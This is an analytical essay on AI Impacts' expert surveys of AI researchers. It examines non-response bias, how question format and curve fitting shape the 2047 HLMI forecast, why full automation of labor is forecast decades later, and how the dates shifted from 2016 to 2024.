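The shortage of women hardly affects the results, because only about one researcher in ten on the list was a woman. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. If their mean estimate of the risk were 5 points below the men's (a hypothetical figure), correcting the imbalance would lower the overall mean by less than a fifth of a point. Correcting the shortage of people who studied in Asia would instead raise the risk estimate and bring forward the expected date of HLMI, because they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents and gave a higher median probability of extinction or disempowerment.

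The check can't detect whether opinion affects who responds among people with the same measured traits. Two professors of the same age, sex and citation count may disagree completely about AI risk, and only the worried one may respond. Grace and colleagues also found that most of the traits they looked up had no significant relation to people's forecasts. They present this as reassuring, and it does mean that an imbalance in those traits does little harm. But it also means that a good match on those traits is very weak evidence that the two groups have the same opinions.

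The best evidence comes from respondents who had hardly thought about the subject. AI Impacts asked people how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and looked separately at those who answered "very little" or "a little" (the example given for "a little" was that the topic had come up in conversation a few times). They are unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about extinction, and few of them would recognise Grace's name. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for respondents as a whole, so the overall median is not due to people who were already committed to worrying about AI.

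People who had thought a lot about the subject could still be raising the mean, since they gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. But there aren't enough of them to raise it far. If the 10.3% who had given the subject a great deal of thought had the same mean as the Harvard audience, 50.5%, excluding them all would still leave a mean of about 12.3%.

A milder kind of selection is much harder to rule out. Among researchers who have barely thought about AI risk, those who find the future of AI a little alarming may be a little more willing to spend 16 minutes on the survey. Respondents would then be more worried than their equally uninformed colleagues, and comparing groups of respondents would not reveal this. The matching medians are also less informative than they look, because many people answer in round numbers. If 30% of one group and 48% of another answer below 5%, both groups can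 still have a median of exactly 5%.

Grace lists non-response among the survey's main limitations and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether the results change. For example, if AI Impacts offered a random group $300, 40% of them might respond instead of 15%. If the mean estimate of extinction risk in that group were 12% instead of 16.2%, the extra respondents would have a mean of about 9.5%. The experiment would directly measure how some people who normally wouldn't respond differ from those who do, but it would still miss people who refuse on principle or don't read e-mails from strangers.

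## Two ways of asking for a date, and how the answers are combined

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts drew curves from respondents' answers and averaged them to forecast a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. It did not ask anyone about that year specifically. If it had used only one of its two question formats, the date would have been 2040 or 2057, depending on which.

### Two formats, two dates

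Fixed-probabilities questions give respondents a probability and ask for a date, while fixed-years questions do the reverse. For HLMI, the only milestone with a 40-year interval, AI Impacts (2022) asked the fixed-years group about 10, 20 and 40 years. Accounts of the first wave differ slightly. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) lists 10, 25 and 50 years, whereas the 2025 paper traces the mistaken 40-year question back to the earlier waves.

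Someone with a settled view would describe the same curve in either format. If she thinks there is an even chance of HLMI within 20 years, she should answer "20" when asked for the number of years until a 50% chance, and "50%" when asked for the chance within 20 years. Grace and colleagues call the formats logically equivalent, but in 2016 the format affected the answers to every question about dates, as it had in the pilot studies.

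*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Tom Adamczewski, 2024) gives the unprocessed answers to the 2023 HLMI question. The last column leaves out the lowest and highest 15% of answers.

| Question | Median answer | Middle 70% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 years | 2 to 20 years |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 years | 7 to 50 years |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 years | 15 to 100 years |
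| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% to 50% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 4% to 75% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | 10% to 95% |

The median respondent in the fixed-probabilities group expected a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years. In the fixed-years group, the median chance was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. The software assigned people to the groups at random, so a difference this large almost certainly comes from how the question was asked.

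The processed results show the same gap. When Grace and colleagues combined the 2023 answers for each format separately, the combined forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years for the fixed-probabilities group and after 34 years for the fixed-years group. They report that fixed-years questions also produced later dates in 2022, but don't say how much later. For 2016, a regression that controlled for region, gender, seniority and citations put the fixed-years dates about 1.4 times as far away as the fixed-probabilities dates, though the true ratio could have been anything from almost 1 to almost 2.

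The gap also appears in forecasts about nearer, more ordinary events. Adamczewski found that the median fixed-years respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, while about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group expected a 50% chance by then or sooner.

Grace and her co-authors don't explain the gap in either paper. In 2017 they wrote that earlier forecasting research had found similar differences, but gave no clear guidance on which format is more accurate. One guess is that unsure people tend to type small numbers, which produce an early date when the answer is in years and a late one when it is a percentage. It may also matter that the fixed-probabilities question asks when the chance will reach 90%, which suggests that it will. A sceptic has to write "never" to object, but can just enter 0% in the fixed-years question.

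*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and the public when AI systems with subjective experience would exist. Researchers given fixed years put the chance by 2030 at 30% on average, compared with 15% for those given fixed probabilities. For 2060 the order was reversed, with averages of 54% and 60%. The fixed-years questions therefore produced a flatter curve, whereas both guesses predict that such questions will always make a milestone look further away. The effect seems to depend on the subject or on details of the questions, so it would be risky to correct other surveys by doubling or halving their dates.

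The format also matters for comparisons with older surveys. Müller and Bostrom's survey and Walsh's survey both used fixed-probabilities questions, so the fairest comparison is with the ESPAI's answers in that format. In 2016, the median year those answers gave for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2057, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The published forecast, which combined both formats, was 2061.

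### From three answers to one date

AI Impacts turns each respondent's three answers into a complete curve by fitting a gamma distribution, which gives the probability that the milestone arrives within *t* years as

F(*t*) = 1 / (Γ(*k*) θ^*k*) × ∫₀^*t* *x*^(*k*−1) e^(−*x*/θ) d*x*.

Here *k* sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches or squeezes it along the time axis, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. Software looks for the values of *k* and θ that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the three probabilities the person gave and the corresponding probabilities on the curve.

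A curve with two adjustable numbers can't pass through every set of three points, so the fit is often inexact. The curve also always climbs towards 100%, as *Forecasting AI Progress* points out. If someone thinks there is a 30% chance that machines will never reach the milestone, a gamma curve can only treat that as a 30% chance that they reach it in the very distant future.

The team then averages the curves year by year, and the headline date is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%.

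Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe answer a fixed-probabilities question as shown below. Their answers lie almost exactly on the simplest kind of gamma curve, with *k* equal to 1, where the chance that the milestone has not yet arrived halves at regular intervals (every 15 years for Ana). The last two columns give the probabilities on their fitted curves.

| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Probability within 20 years | Probability within 30 years |
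|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 years | 15 years | 50 years | 60% | 75% |
| Ben | 3 years | 20 years | 66 years | 50% | 65% |
| Chloe | 30 years | 200 years | 664 years | 7% | 10% |
| Average probability | – | – | – | 39% | 50% |

The median of their 50% dates is Ben's, which is 20 years away. But the average probability after 20 years is only 39%, because Chloe's is so low, and it takes about 30 years to reach 50%. If they had answered in 2023, the headline date would be 2053, ten years after the median of their individual dates. The mean of the three dates would be much later, 78 years away.

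If Chloe had said "never", the headline date would move back only five more years, since her probability can't fall below zero. A very early date can also move the result. If Chloe had given an even chance within 2 years, with a curve of the same kind, the average would reach 50% after about 8 years, although the median of the three 50% dates would be 15 years.

Averaging also spreads the forecast out. Ana is 90% sure the milestone will arrive within 50 years, and Ben is nearly as sure, but Chloe's forecast keeps the average curve below 90% for more than 300 years. A flat average curve can therefore come from people who are each fairly confident but disagree with one another.

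*Forecasting AI Progress* describes another way to combine answers, by taking the median of the respondents' fitted values for *k* and the median for θ and drawing a single gamma curve from the two. For the 2019 survey, this gave a steeper curve than averaging the probabilities would have. Zhang and her co-authors think this is partly because a gamma curve always climbs to 100%, and they advise caution about the distant end of the curve.

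### Adamczewski's reanalysis

In a report that AI Impacts published in December 2024, Adamczewski tested how much these choices affected the 2023 results. In *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts recommended the report and introduced its open-source code, which anyone can use to try other methods. AI Impacts planned to use the code for later waves of the survey.

The next table shows how different choices change the date for a 50% chance. The dates for the separate formats come from Grace and colleagues, and the other comparisons come from Adamczewski.

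| Method | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Published method for HLMI | 2047 |
| Fixed-probabilities answers only | 2040 |
| Fixed-years answers only | 2057 |
| More flexible curves, or another measure of fit | Almost unchanged |
| Median probability for each year instead of the mean | Very similar |
| HLMI and full automation of labor pooled, with flexible curves and the median | 2073 |

The choice of curve mattered least, even though some of the gamma fits were very poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski blames the use of squared gaps, which counts a five-point difference near 99% the same as one near 50%. He thinks this caused extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers he examined. He prefers log loss, which penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily, and curves of his own design that pass through all three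 points.

Neither change moved the combined forecast much. Adamczewski suggests that this is because most of the original fits were acceptable. The position of the headline date probably also helps. It is 24 years after the survey, which falls between the 20-year and 40-year questions and between the median answers for a 50% and a 90% chance, so for most respondents any sensible curve has to pass through roughly the same place. Adamczewski's own curves are proprietary, but this is less of a concern because they barely changed the result.

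Using the median probability for each year instead of the mean leaves the 50% date about the same, but gives lower probabilities in the early years and higher ones later. This is because a few enthusiasts pull the mean up in the early years and a few sceptics pull it down in the later years, while the median doesn't depend on how extreme their answers are.

Adamczewski chose the median because it gives the same curve whether one combines the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability. He calls the mean a reasonable option and has very low confidence that the median is an improvement. He also considered the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 3.2%. If the 1% forecast is changed to 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean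 of odds falls to about 1.0%. This method fails on the survey data because many respondents' curves are practically at 0% or 100% in any given year, and a single answer of exactly 0% can force the combined probability to zero.

Pooling HLMI with full automation of labor (FAOL) must account for almost all of the 26 years between 2047 and 2073, since Adamczewski's other changes hardly move the 50% date. The FAOL question asks about occupations instead of tasks, and respondents gave much later dates for it. Adamczewski weighted the two questions equally, although more than twice as many people answered the one on HLMI.

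He argues that the two questions describe nearly the same event, and that publishing two dates lets people pick the one they like. Of the 20 articles he checked that cited the 2023 results, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and 13 gave neither. The sample is small, but it supports his claim that the later date goes unreported.

Pooling the answers with equal weight is a judgement, and different weights would give a different date. A date roughly midway between two very different forecasts may also describe neither group's view. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in this change, so 2073 is a poor replacement for 2047 as the date researchers expect.

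A forum post about the report is titled *Experts’ AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* The 2073 date is later than the HLMI date, which is the only one some readers had heard, but the survey respondents had not changed their answers. It is also 43 years earlier than the published FAOL date of 2116.

His advice on presentation is more convincing than the new date. He is most confident in his recommendation to show how much researchers disagree. In his pooled results, the middle half of respondents gave chances of full automation by 2048 ranging from 1% to 60%. Earlier charts showed a 95% confidence interval around the average curve, which is narrow because thousands of people answered. That interval measures how precisely the survey estimates the average, but a casual reader could easily mistake it for agreement among researchers.

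Adamczewski also recommends giving at least two points on the curve instead of one date, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. For the shortest summaries, he suggests saying that full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". That wording is less helpful because it leaves out the 20% chance that this happens before 2048.

### What "50% by 2047" means

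Writers, including Sarma and colleagues, often call 2047 the median forecast. This is correct if it means the midpoint of the combined curve, but readers can easily take it to mean the date given by the middle researcher. In 2023, only half the sample gave 50% dates, and their median was 20 years away, or 2043.

The forecast also doesn't mean that most researchers expect HLMI by 2047. Whether they do depends on which form of the question the software happened to show them. At least half of the fixed-probabilities group thought the chance would reach 50% by 2043. But at least half of the fixed-years group gave a chance of 50% or less by 2063, so they can't have thought HLMI more likely than not by 2047. Adamczewski mentions that a purist might call expert opinion undefined or unstable for this reason, though he still thinks a combined figure is useful.

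A 50% chance by 2047 also leaves a 50% chance that HLMI comes later or never. The same curve gives a 10% chance by 2027 and an 80% chance by 2110, so even the earlier of the survey's two forecasts leaves a 20% chance that HLMI has not arrived 87 years after the survey. A government that plans only for 2047 would be unprepared for HLMI arriving decades earlier or later, both of which respondents thought possible.

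Respondents to the HLMI question are told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", a condition that headlines tend to omit. A world war that closed laboratories would presumably count as a disruption, but the wording leaves open whether a legal moratorium on AI research would. If disruption would delay HLMI, the unconditional chance of HLMI by 2047 should be lower than 50%. For example, if there were a 20% chance of a major disruption before 2047, and HLMI would then have only a 10% chance of arriving by that year, the overall chance would be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. The FAOL question has no such instruction, so Adamczewski's pooled date of 2073 mixes forecasts that assume undisrupted science with forecasts that may not.

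## Why automating every task is forecast decades before automating every occupation

In 2023, the researchers who answered the question about tasks gave a combined forecast of an even chance that machines could do every task by 2047, while those who answered the question about occupations gave 2116 for every occupation. These dates are inconsistent, because machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation.

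### Two definitions of nearly the same event

The questionnaire in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* sets the same standard for both milestones. HLMI requires machines to beat human workers on quality and cost at every task, and FAOL requires that, for every occupation, "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Both groups of respondents are told to ignore the inherent advantages of being human and to "think feasibility, not adoption". The FAOL definition even refers to an occupation as "the task".

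The puzzle takes four steps:

1. Once HLMI exists, machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.
2. An occupation consists of tasks, including the task of coordinating the others.
3. Machines can therefore do the whole of any occupation better and more cheaply than people.
4. That is FAOL, so FAOL comes no later than HLMI.

FAOL could come first, because some tasks, such as winning at charades, are nobody's job. The second step is the easiest to dispute, because someone might think a job involves more than tasks, such as taking the blame for mistakes or having a client's trust. But respondents were told to ignore the inherent advantages of being human, which should remove most of this objection. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising, since reaching HLMI seems to mean that FAOL has already happened or is close.

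The gap has appeared in every wave. The last column below shows the years from the survey to the FAOL date divided by the years from the survey to the HLMI date.

| Wave | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years | FAOL wait ÷ HLMI wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

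The FAOL date from the 2016 survey varies slightly between accounts. Grace and colleagues reported it as 122 years away in their paper on that survey but rounded this to 120 in the abstract, and their later paper gives 2136. The 2024 dates come from Portfolio.

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts has almost halved since 2022. Both dates have moved closer to the present, but the HLMI date has moved proportionally more, so the forecasts aren't converging in relative terms. In 2016, respondents expected FAOL to take 2.7 times as long as HLMI, and in 2024 about four times as long.

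The size of the gap also depends on the probability chosen. In 2023, the combined forecasts gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037, a gap of ten years. When Adamczewski recalculated the curves with the published method, they gave an 80% chance of HLMI by 2110 and of FAOL by 2843, a gap of 733 years. He also found that, for the years 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents gave FAOL almost no chance and another thought it almost certain. The 2116 date falls between these groups' forecasts, so it probably reflects few respondents' views.

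The gap is just as clear in the unprocessed answers, so curve fitting didn't create it. The median respondent expected a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years and of FAOL within 70. When asked instead for the chance within 20 years, respondents gave a median of 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

### Which explanations fit the data

Differences between respondents are unlikely to explain the gap, because AI Impacts' software randomly assigns some participants to the HLMI question and others to the FAOL question. With 1,714 answers to one question and 774 to the other, chance can't plausibly produce a gap of 69 years, let alone a similar gap in four waves. In 2016 the gap also appeared in different regional groups. Respondents who had studied in Asia put HLMI 30 years away and FAOL 104, while those who had studied in North America gave 74 and 169.

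Each respondent sees only one of the two questions, so no one has contradicted themselves or had to reconcile the two answers.

The gap also doesn't come from people who think some jobs will never be automatable. In the 2023 fixed-probabilities answers, the mean time to a 50% chance of FAOL was 784,000 years. The team counted "never" as 100 million years, so fewer than 1% of that group can have answered "never".

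**The assumption about disruption.** Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption, so the FAOL group may have allowed for wars or other disasters. The 2023 answers show how much they would have had to allow. On average, respondents gave HLMI a 34.7% chance within 20 years and FAOL a 12.3% chance. Suppose both groups had the same event in mind, and *d* is the probability of a disruption that prevents it for those 20 years. Then

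(1 − *d*) × 34.7% = 12.3%,

which makes *d* about 65%. It is hard to believe that AI researchers in 2023 thought a disaster on that scale was more likely than not by 2043. If *d* were 10%, the assumption would lower the 34.7% only to about 31%.

**Reading "automatable" as "automated".** In the preprint of the 2023 results, Grace and colleagues write that, based on their experience testing the questions, some respondents may have thought FAOL required firms to adopt the machines. This is an easy mistake to make, and Sarma and colleagues make it in their review, which describes FAOL as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability. However, language models drafted much of the review, so it is poor evidence of how researchers read the survey questions.

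If many respondents had mistakenly included the time needed for adoption, all the occupations should have late dates, because firms take time to replace any kind of worker. But in 2016 the combined forecast gave an even chance of automating truck driving by 2027 and retail sales by 2031, only 11 and 15 years after the survey. In 2023 the median respondent asked about fixed years gave a 50% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job within 20 years, compared with 30% for HLMI. Some respondents may still have added time for adoption in legally protected professions such as medicine, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

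The preprint also suggests that people may think of occupations, but not tasks, as involving physical work. The survey's task forecasts give this little support. Respondents expected an even chance that a machine could install the electrical wiring in a new home within 17 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI. The comparison is imperfect because the wiring question doesn't require the machine to be cheaper than an electrician, but that requirement would have to add many years to close the gap between the wiring forecast and the forecast for automating every occupation.

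The order of the questions may contribute to the gap. Before respondents reach the question about full automation of labor (FAOL), they forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople, AI researchers and an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated, so they have just been thinking about difficult jobs. The group asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) doesn't answer these questions first.

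The 2016 results for these jobs are the most useful evidence on the puzzle. The combined forecast for surgeons was 2053, so three of the four jobs came before the HLMI date of 2061. The exception was AI research, the respondents' own job. Respondents who had studied in Europe gave it an even chance of being automated within 80 years, those who had studied in Asia within 109, and those who had studied in North America within 124. The HLMI group expected machines to do *every* task in 45 years. So the contradiction appears even when respondents are asked about a single occupation rather than all of them.

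This also counts against the explanations based on adoption and physical work. AI researchers do little manual work, and it is hard to think of a profession that would adopt AI faster.

The jobs that respondents in 2023 named as among the last to be automated fit the same pattern. When the team sorted the answers into standard occupational categories, the most common was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49), and the arts, media and sport (39). Researchers may overrate the difficulty of work like their own because they know it in detail. They may also reason that AI research has to be automated last, since somebody must automate everything else first. Either way, they have a reason to give a late date when asked about occupations that include their own, and they might not think of it when asked about "every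 task".

Thinking about occupations separately can also change the probability people give for automating all of them. Suppose someone gives each of ten hard occupations an 80% chance of being automatable by 2060. If the ten are independent, the chance that all of them are automatable is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. If they all depend on the same breakthrough, the chance is still 80%. People may answer closer to 80% when they vaguely picture "every task" as a whole, and closer to 11% when they have just gone through a list of occupations.

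The 2016 evidence is limited because only a subset of that wave's 352 respondents answered the questions on occupations, and the forecast date for automating AI researchers' work has since moved earlier. The answers are also somewhat inconsistent. Among respondents who had studied in Asia, the forecast date for automating AI research was five years later than the one for full automation of labor (FAOL), even though FAOL includes AI research.

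Some respondents may interpret "task" narrowly. In machine learning, a task is often a well-defined problem with a score, such as labelling images. A respondent who reads the HLMI question this way is forecasting something much easier to achieve than automating all work.

Another part of the survey gives some support to this. AI Impacts asks people how long they have worked in their area and what share of the distance to human-level performance on its tasks the field has covered in that time. If it covered 20% in 5 years, the rest would take another 20 years at the same speed. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 for FAOL. Perhaps the HLMI group was imagining the kind of tasks AI researchers study.

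Respondents may also not have taken "every" literally. They gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, which is three years longer than they gave for every task. But only about 250 people answered each task question, so the three-year difference could easily be noise.

The most likely explanation is that respondents asked about occupations think of specific difficult jobs, while those asked about tasks think of tasks in general, or of the tasks in AI research. The surveys can't show how much each of these tendencies contributes to the gap. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause. According to Portfolio, they still called it unclear after the 2024 wave, but thought differences in the definitions and in how the questions were asked might contribute.

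### How to separate the remaining explanations

Some of this work can be done without a new survey, by using the public data to compare each person's FAOL date with the latest date they gave for any single occupation. If the two usually match, people are probably basing FAOL on the hardest job they can think of. If FAOL is usually much later, something about the word "all" must be adding time. The questionnaire also has an optional box for comments on how people interpreted these questions, and those comments might show how many had adoption in mind.

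The other explanations need an experiment in which the software randomly assigns people to different versions of the questions:

| Version | What it would show |
|---|---|
| FAOL without the questions on single occupations | Whether going through a list of jobs makes FAOL later |
| HLMI after the questions on single occupations | Whether the same list makes HLMI later |
| FAOL with the assumption of undisrupted science | How much the fear of disruption matters |
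| FAOL with a check question on whether unused machines would count | How many people read it as requiring adoption |
| HLMI with a reminder that it covers every task in every job | How many people read "task" narrowly |
| Both questions, one after the other | Which answer people change when they notice the conflict |

In 2023, 2,488 people answered one of the two questions. Dividing them among six versions would have given each version about 415 answers, slightly more than the FAOL question received in each of its two formats. The last version may be the most useful because it would show which date researchers prefer after seeing both. AI Impacts would have to keep giving the original questions to some respondents so it could still compare survey waves.

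### Which date to use

Adamczewski argues for pooling the answers about tasks and occupations, which gives 2073 for the 2023 wave. He says that a single headline figure is needed, and that AI Impacts already combines the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers even though they disagree, so anyone who objects to pooling should also want those published separately. This is a fair criticism, but the two formats describe the same event in the same words, while the people answering about tasks and occupations may have pictured different events. If they did, an average of their answers isn't a forecast of either event.

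The case for using only the HLMI date is that more than twice as many people answered the question, which also states its assumption about disruption and is closer to the questions in other surveys. The case for using only the FAOL date is that respondents have first thought about actual jobs, and that a government preparing for mass unemployment cares more about occupations than tasks. But thinking longer doesn't always improve an answer. If the list of jobs mostly reminds researchers how hard their own work is, the FAOL date could be too late.

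It is better to quote both dates and say that nobody knows why they differ. The HLMI date moved by 19 years between 2016 and 2024, while the smallest gap between the two questions in any wave was 56 years, so a reader who sees only one date can't tell how much the forecast depends on the wording. The dates for a 10% chance are also useful, since many decisions don't depend on when full automation becomes more likely than not. In the 2023 survey, the forecasts for both questions reached 10% before 2040.

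## How the forecast dates have moved since 2016

From 2016 to 2022, the combined forecast for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved only a year or two earlier. It moved about thirteen years earlier over the next fourteen months, and another five by December 2024. The table includes the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which used a definition that is easier to meet.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | Years left at the time | Time since previous ESPAI wave | Fall in years left since that wave |
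|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 2061 | 45 | – | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2060 | 41 | – | – |
| ESPAI 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 | 6 years | 8 |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 14 months | 13 |
| ESPAI 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 14 months | 6 |

AI Impacts has published two forecast dates from the 2022 wave. The blog post *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace 2022), published the day after the survey closed, gives 2059. The journal paper by Grace and colleagues gives 2060, and Portfolio's report on the 2024 wave gives 2059. The difference is probably due to rounding, since the blog post and the journal paper both put the forecast 37 years away. Counting from August 2022, 37 years ends in 2059, but 37 years and five months, which also rounds to 37 years, ends in January 2060.

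### Calendar dates and years left

The last column shows a bigger change than the dates do because it also counts the time that passed between surveys. Grace described the 2022 forecast as about eight years shorter than the 2016 one, but six of those years were the gap between the two surveys. If the forecast for human-level AI had still been 45 years away in 2022, the date would have been 2067.

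Even an unchanged forecast date implies that researchers expect slightly faster progress than before. The 2023 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If 2027 ends without HLMI and researchers have learned nothing else, they should rule out that 10% and move their 50% date to the point where the old forecast reaches 55% (the 10% plus half of the remaining 90%). That point is some years after 2047, so if a new survey still gave 2047, something would have made researchers expect faster progress.

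Extending the trend is a bad way to forecast HLMI. The number of years left fell by six between the last two waves, and at that speed it would reach zero in the middle of 2028. But a researcher who expects to give an earlier date next year has a reason to give it now. The trend reflects how much researchers have been surprised, and they may not go on being surprised in the same direction.

In calendar terms, the date for a 10% chance moved much less than the date for a 50% chance. Grace and colleagues report that it moved only two years, from 2029 in the 2022 wave to 2027 in the 2023 wave. Someone who cares mainly about the next few years would therefore have seen a much smaller change than the shift in the 50% date suggests. In proportion to the time left, though, the 10% date moved at least as much. The wait for a 10% chance fell from seven years to four, and the wait for a 50% chance fell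 from 37 to 24.

The raw answers are hard to compare between waves because, as Adamczewski points out, fixed-years questions use intervals, which refer to different calendar years each time. "Within 20 years" meant by 2042 in the 2022 survey and by 2043 in the next one. Comparing the waves on the same calendar year requires the fitted curves, despite their faults.

### The 2019 survey and the people it recontacted

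In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers from the same two conferences as the 2016 survey. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of *human-level* machine intelligence by 2060. The survey defined this as machines being able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them, while the ESPAI definition requires every task.

Because the 2019 survey asked about an easier milestone, its date should have been more than one year earlier than 2061 if researchers' views had not changed since 2016. Perhaps they had become a little more cautious, or perhaps respondents don't distinguish much between "almost all" and "every". The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations shows how unpredictably people react to definitions, so the closeness of the 2060 and 2061 dates is only weak evidence that opinion was stable.

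Zhang and colleagues also recontacted people who had answered the 2016 survey. Their answers are better evidence of changed minds than a new sample, because the date from a new sample can also move when new people join the field. For example, if half the field expects HLMI in 2040 and half in 2080, and many young researchers who expect 2040 then join, a new sample will give an earlier date even if nobody has changed their mind.

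Asking the same people also reduces noise. Researchers disagree enormously about HLMI, and two fresh samples will differ partly because one happened to include more sceptics. When each person is compared with their own earlier answer, most of that disagreement cancels out. For a simple mean, the variance of the measured change is

2σ²(1 − ρ) / *n*,

where σ² is the variance of the answers, *n* is the number of people in each wave, and ρ is the correlation between a person's first and second answers. For two separate samples, ρ is zero. If ρ is 0.75, a survey that recontacts people needs only a quarter as many of them for the same precision.

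The recontacted researchers' combined date moved later, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant, so it does not show that they had become more sceptical. But the result also does not support the idea that the 2016 respondents steadily moved their forecasts earlier between 2016 and 2019. Recontacting the same group is also limited because its members get older and it leaves out everyone who has since entered the field.

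### Shorter-term milestones

Forecasts for narrower and mostly nearer goals also tended to move earlier. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 tasks in identical words in 2022 and 2023. The date by which researchers gave AI an even chance of being able to do the task moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11. On average it moved one year earlier, and because the surveys were fourteen months apart, the average wait fell by just over two years.

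The count of 21 out of 32 is weak evidence by itself, since a fair coin would land heads at least that often about 5.5% of the time. The average change is stronger evidence. The paper gives it a standard error of 0.18 years, although the reported standard deviation of 2.0 years across 32 tasks would normally imply about 0.35. Even with the larger figure, the average is nearly three standard errors from zero. However, these calculations treat the tasks as independent, which isn't quite right because each respondent forecast four of them. If the 2023 respondents happened to expect slightly faster progress than those in 2022, many tasks would have moved together.

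Some forecasts moved much further than the average. According to AI Impacts, the expected wait for AI that can write a *New York Times* bestseller fell by more than half, and the new forecast date is around 2030. The forecast for automating the job of AI researcher moved 25 years earlier. Forecasts for the other three jobs on the questionnaire also moved earlier.

In 2023, respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. They thought there was at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, produce a new song that listeners couldn't tell from one by a star such as Taylor Swift, and fine-tune a language model without help. The 33 tasks also included folding laundry and beating novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of play. The Atari task would require AI to learn from much less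 practice than usual.

The six exceptions included proving publishable theorems and solving a long-standing problem in mathematics. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it did either. The mathematics forecasts soon began to look cautious. In April 2024 the AI Index, an annual report on progress in the field, listed competition-level mathematics among the areas where AI trailed people. Three months later, as Grace and colleagues note, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This shows how quickly a list of things AI can't do may go out of date, but it doesn't settle any of the forecasts, because the Olympiad is a contest for school students and was not one of the survey's tasks.

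Grace and colleagues compare forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey. The dates had moved later for 15 tasks and earlier for only three, even though the HLMI date had moved 14 years earlier by 2023.

Part of this is probably an artefact of the question format. Respondents forecast a number of years from the day they answer, so the result can't be a date in the past. If the 2016 group expected AI to do a task by 2020, the 2023 group's date has to be later, even if AI can already do the task. AI Impacts kept all the old tasks in the questionnaire, including any the team might have considered achieved.

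That can't explain the results for jobs. The 2016 forecasts for truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons were all for years after 2023, yet all three had moved later by the 2023 survey. Only the forecast for AI researchers had moved earlier. People may have been disappointed by progress on driving and other physical work but impressed by progress on language and code. The HLMI date is still hard to reconcile with this, since machines that can do every task must be able to drive a truck.

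### Why the date jumped between 2022 and 2023

Between the two waves, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Two open letters about the dangers of AI were also widely publicised, and government interest in regulation rose sharply. These events are the obvious explanation for the jump, but the 2023 survey also had a different invitation list and about four times as many respondents.

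Of the other possible explanations for the change, chance is the easiest to dismiss. Grace and colleagues compared the years that respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave for a 50% chance of HLMI, using Yuen's test, which compares averages after trimming the most extreme answers. A few answers of "never" or a million years therefore couldn't skew the result. If researchers' views had been the same in both years, a difference this large would have appeared in only about one in 10,000 comparisons.

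The forecasts also moved by the same amount in both question formats. Grace reported that between 2022 and 2023 the combined forecast fell from 29 years to 17 for people asked for dates, and from 46 years to 34 for people asked for probabilities, a drop of 12 years in each case. Different people answered each format, so noise is unlikely to have produced both drops. The agreement also suggests that the change doesn't come from how people handle one type of question.

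In 2022 the team made one small change to the processing, replacing "never" with the largest number of years that any other respondent had given rather than with 100 million. This is unlikely to have affected the headline date.

The wider set of venues is a more serious possible explanation for the change in forecast dates. The evidence against it is that Grace and colleagues separately checked the NeurIPS and ICML authors, who made up 58% of the 2023 respondents, and found their opinions very similar to those of the whole sample.

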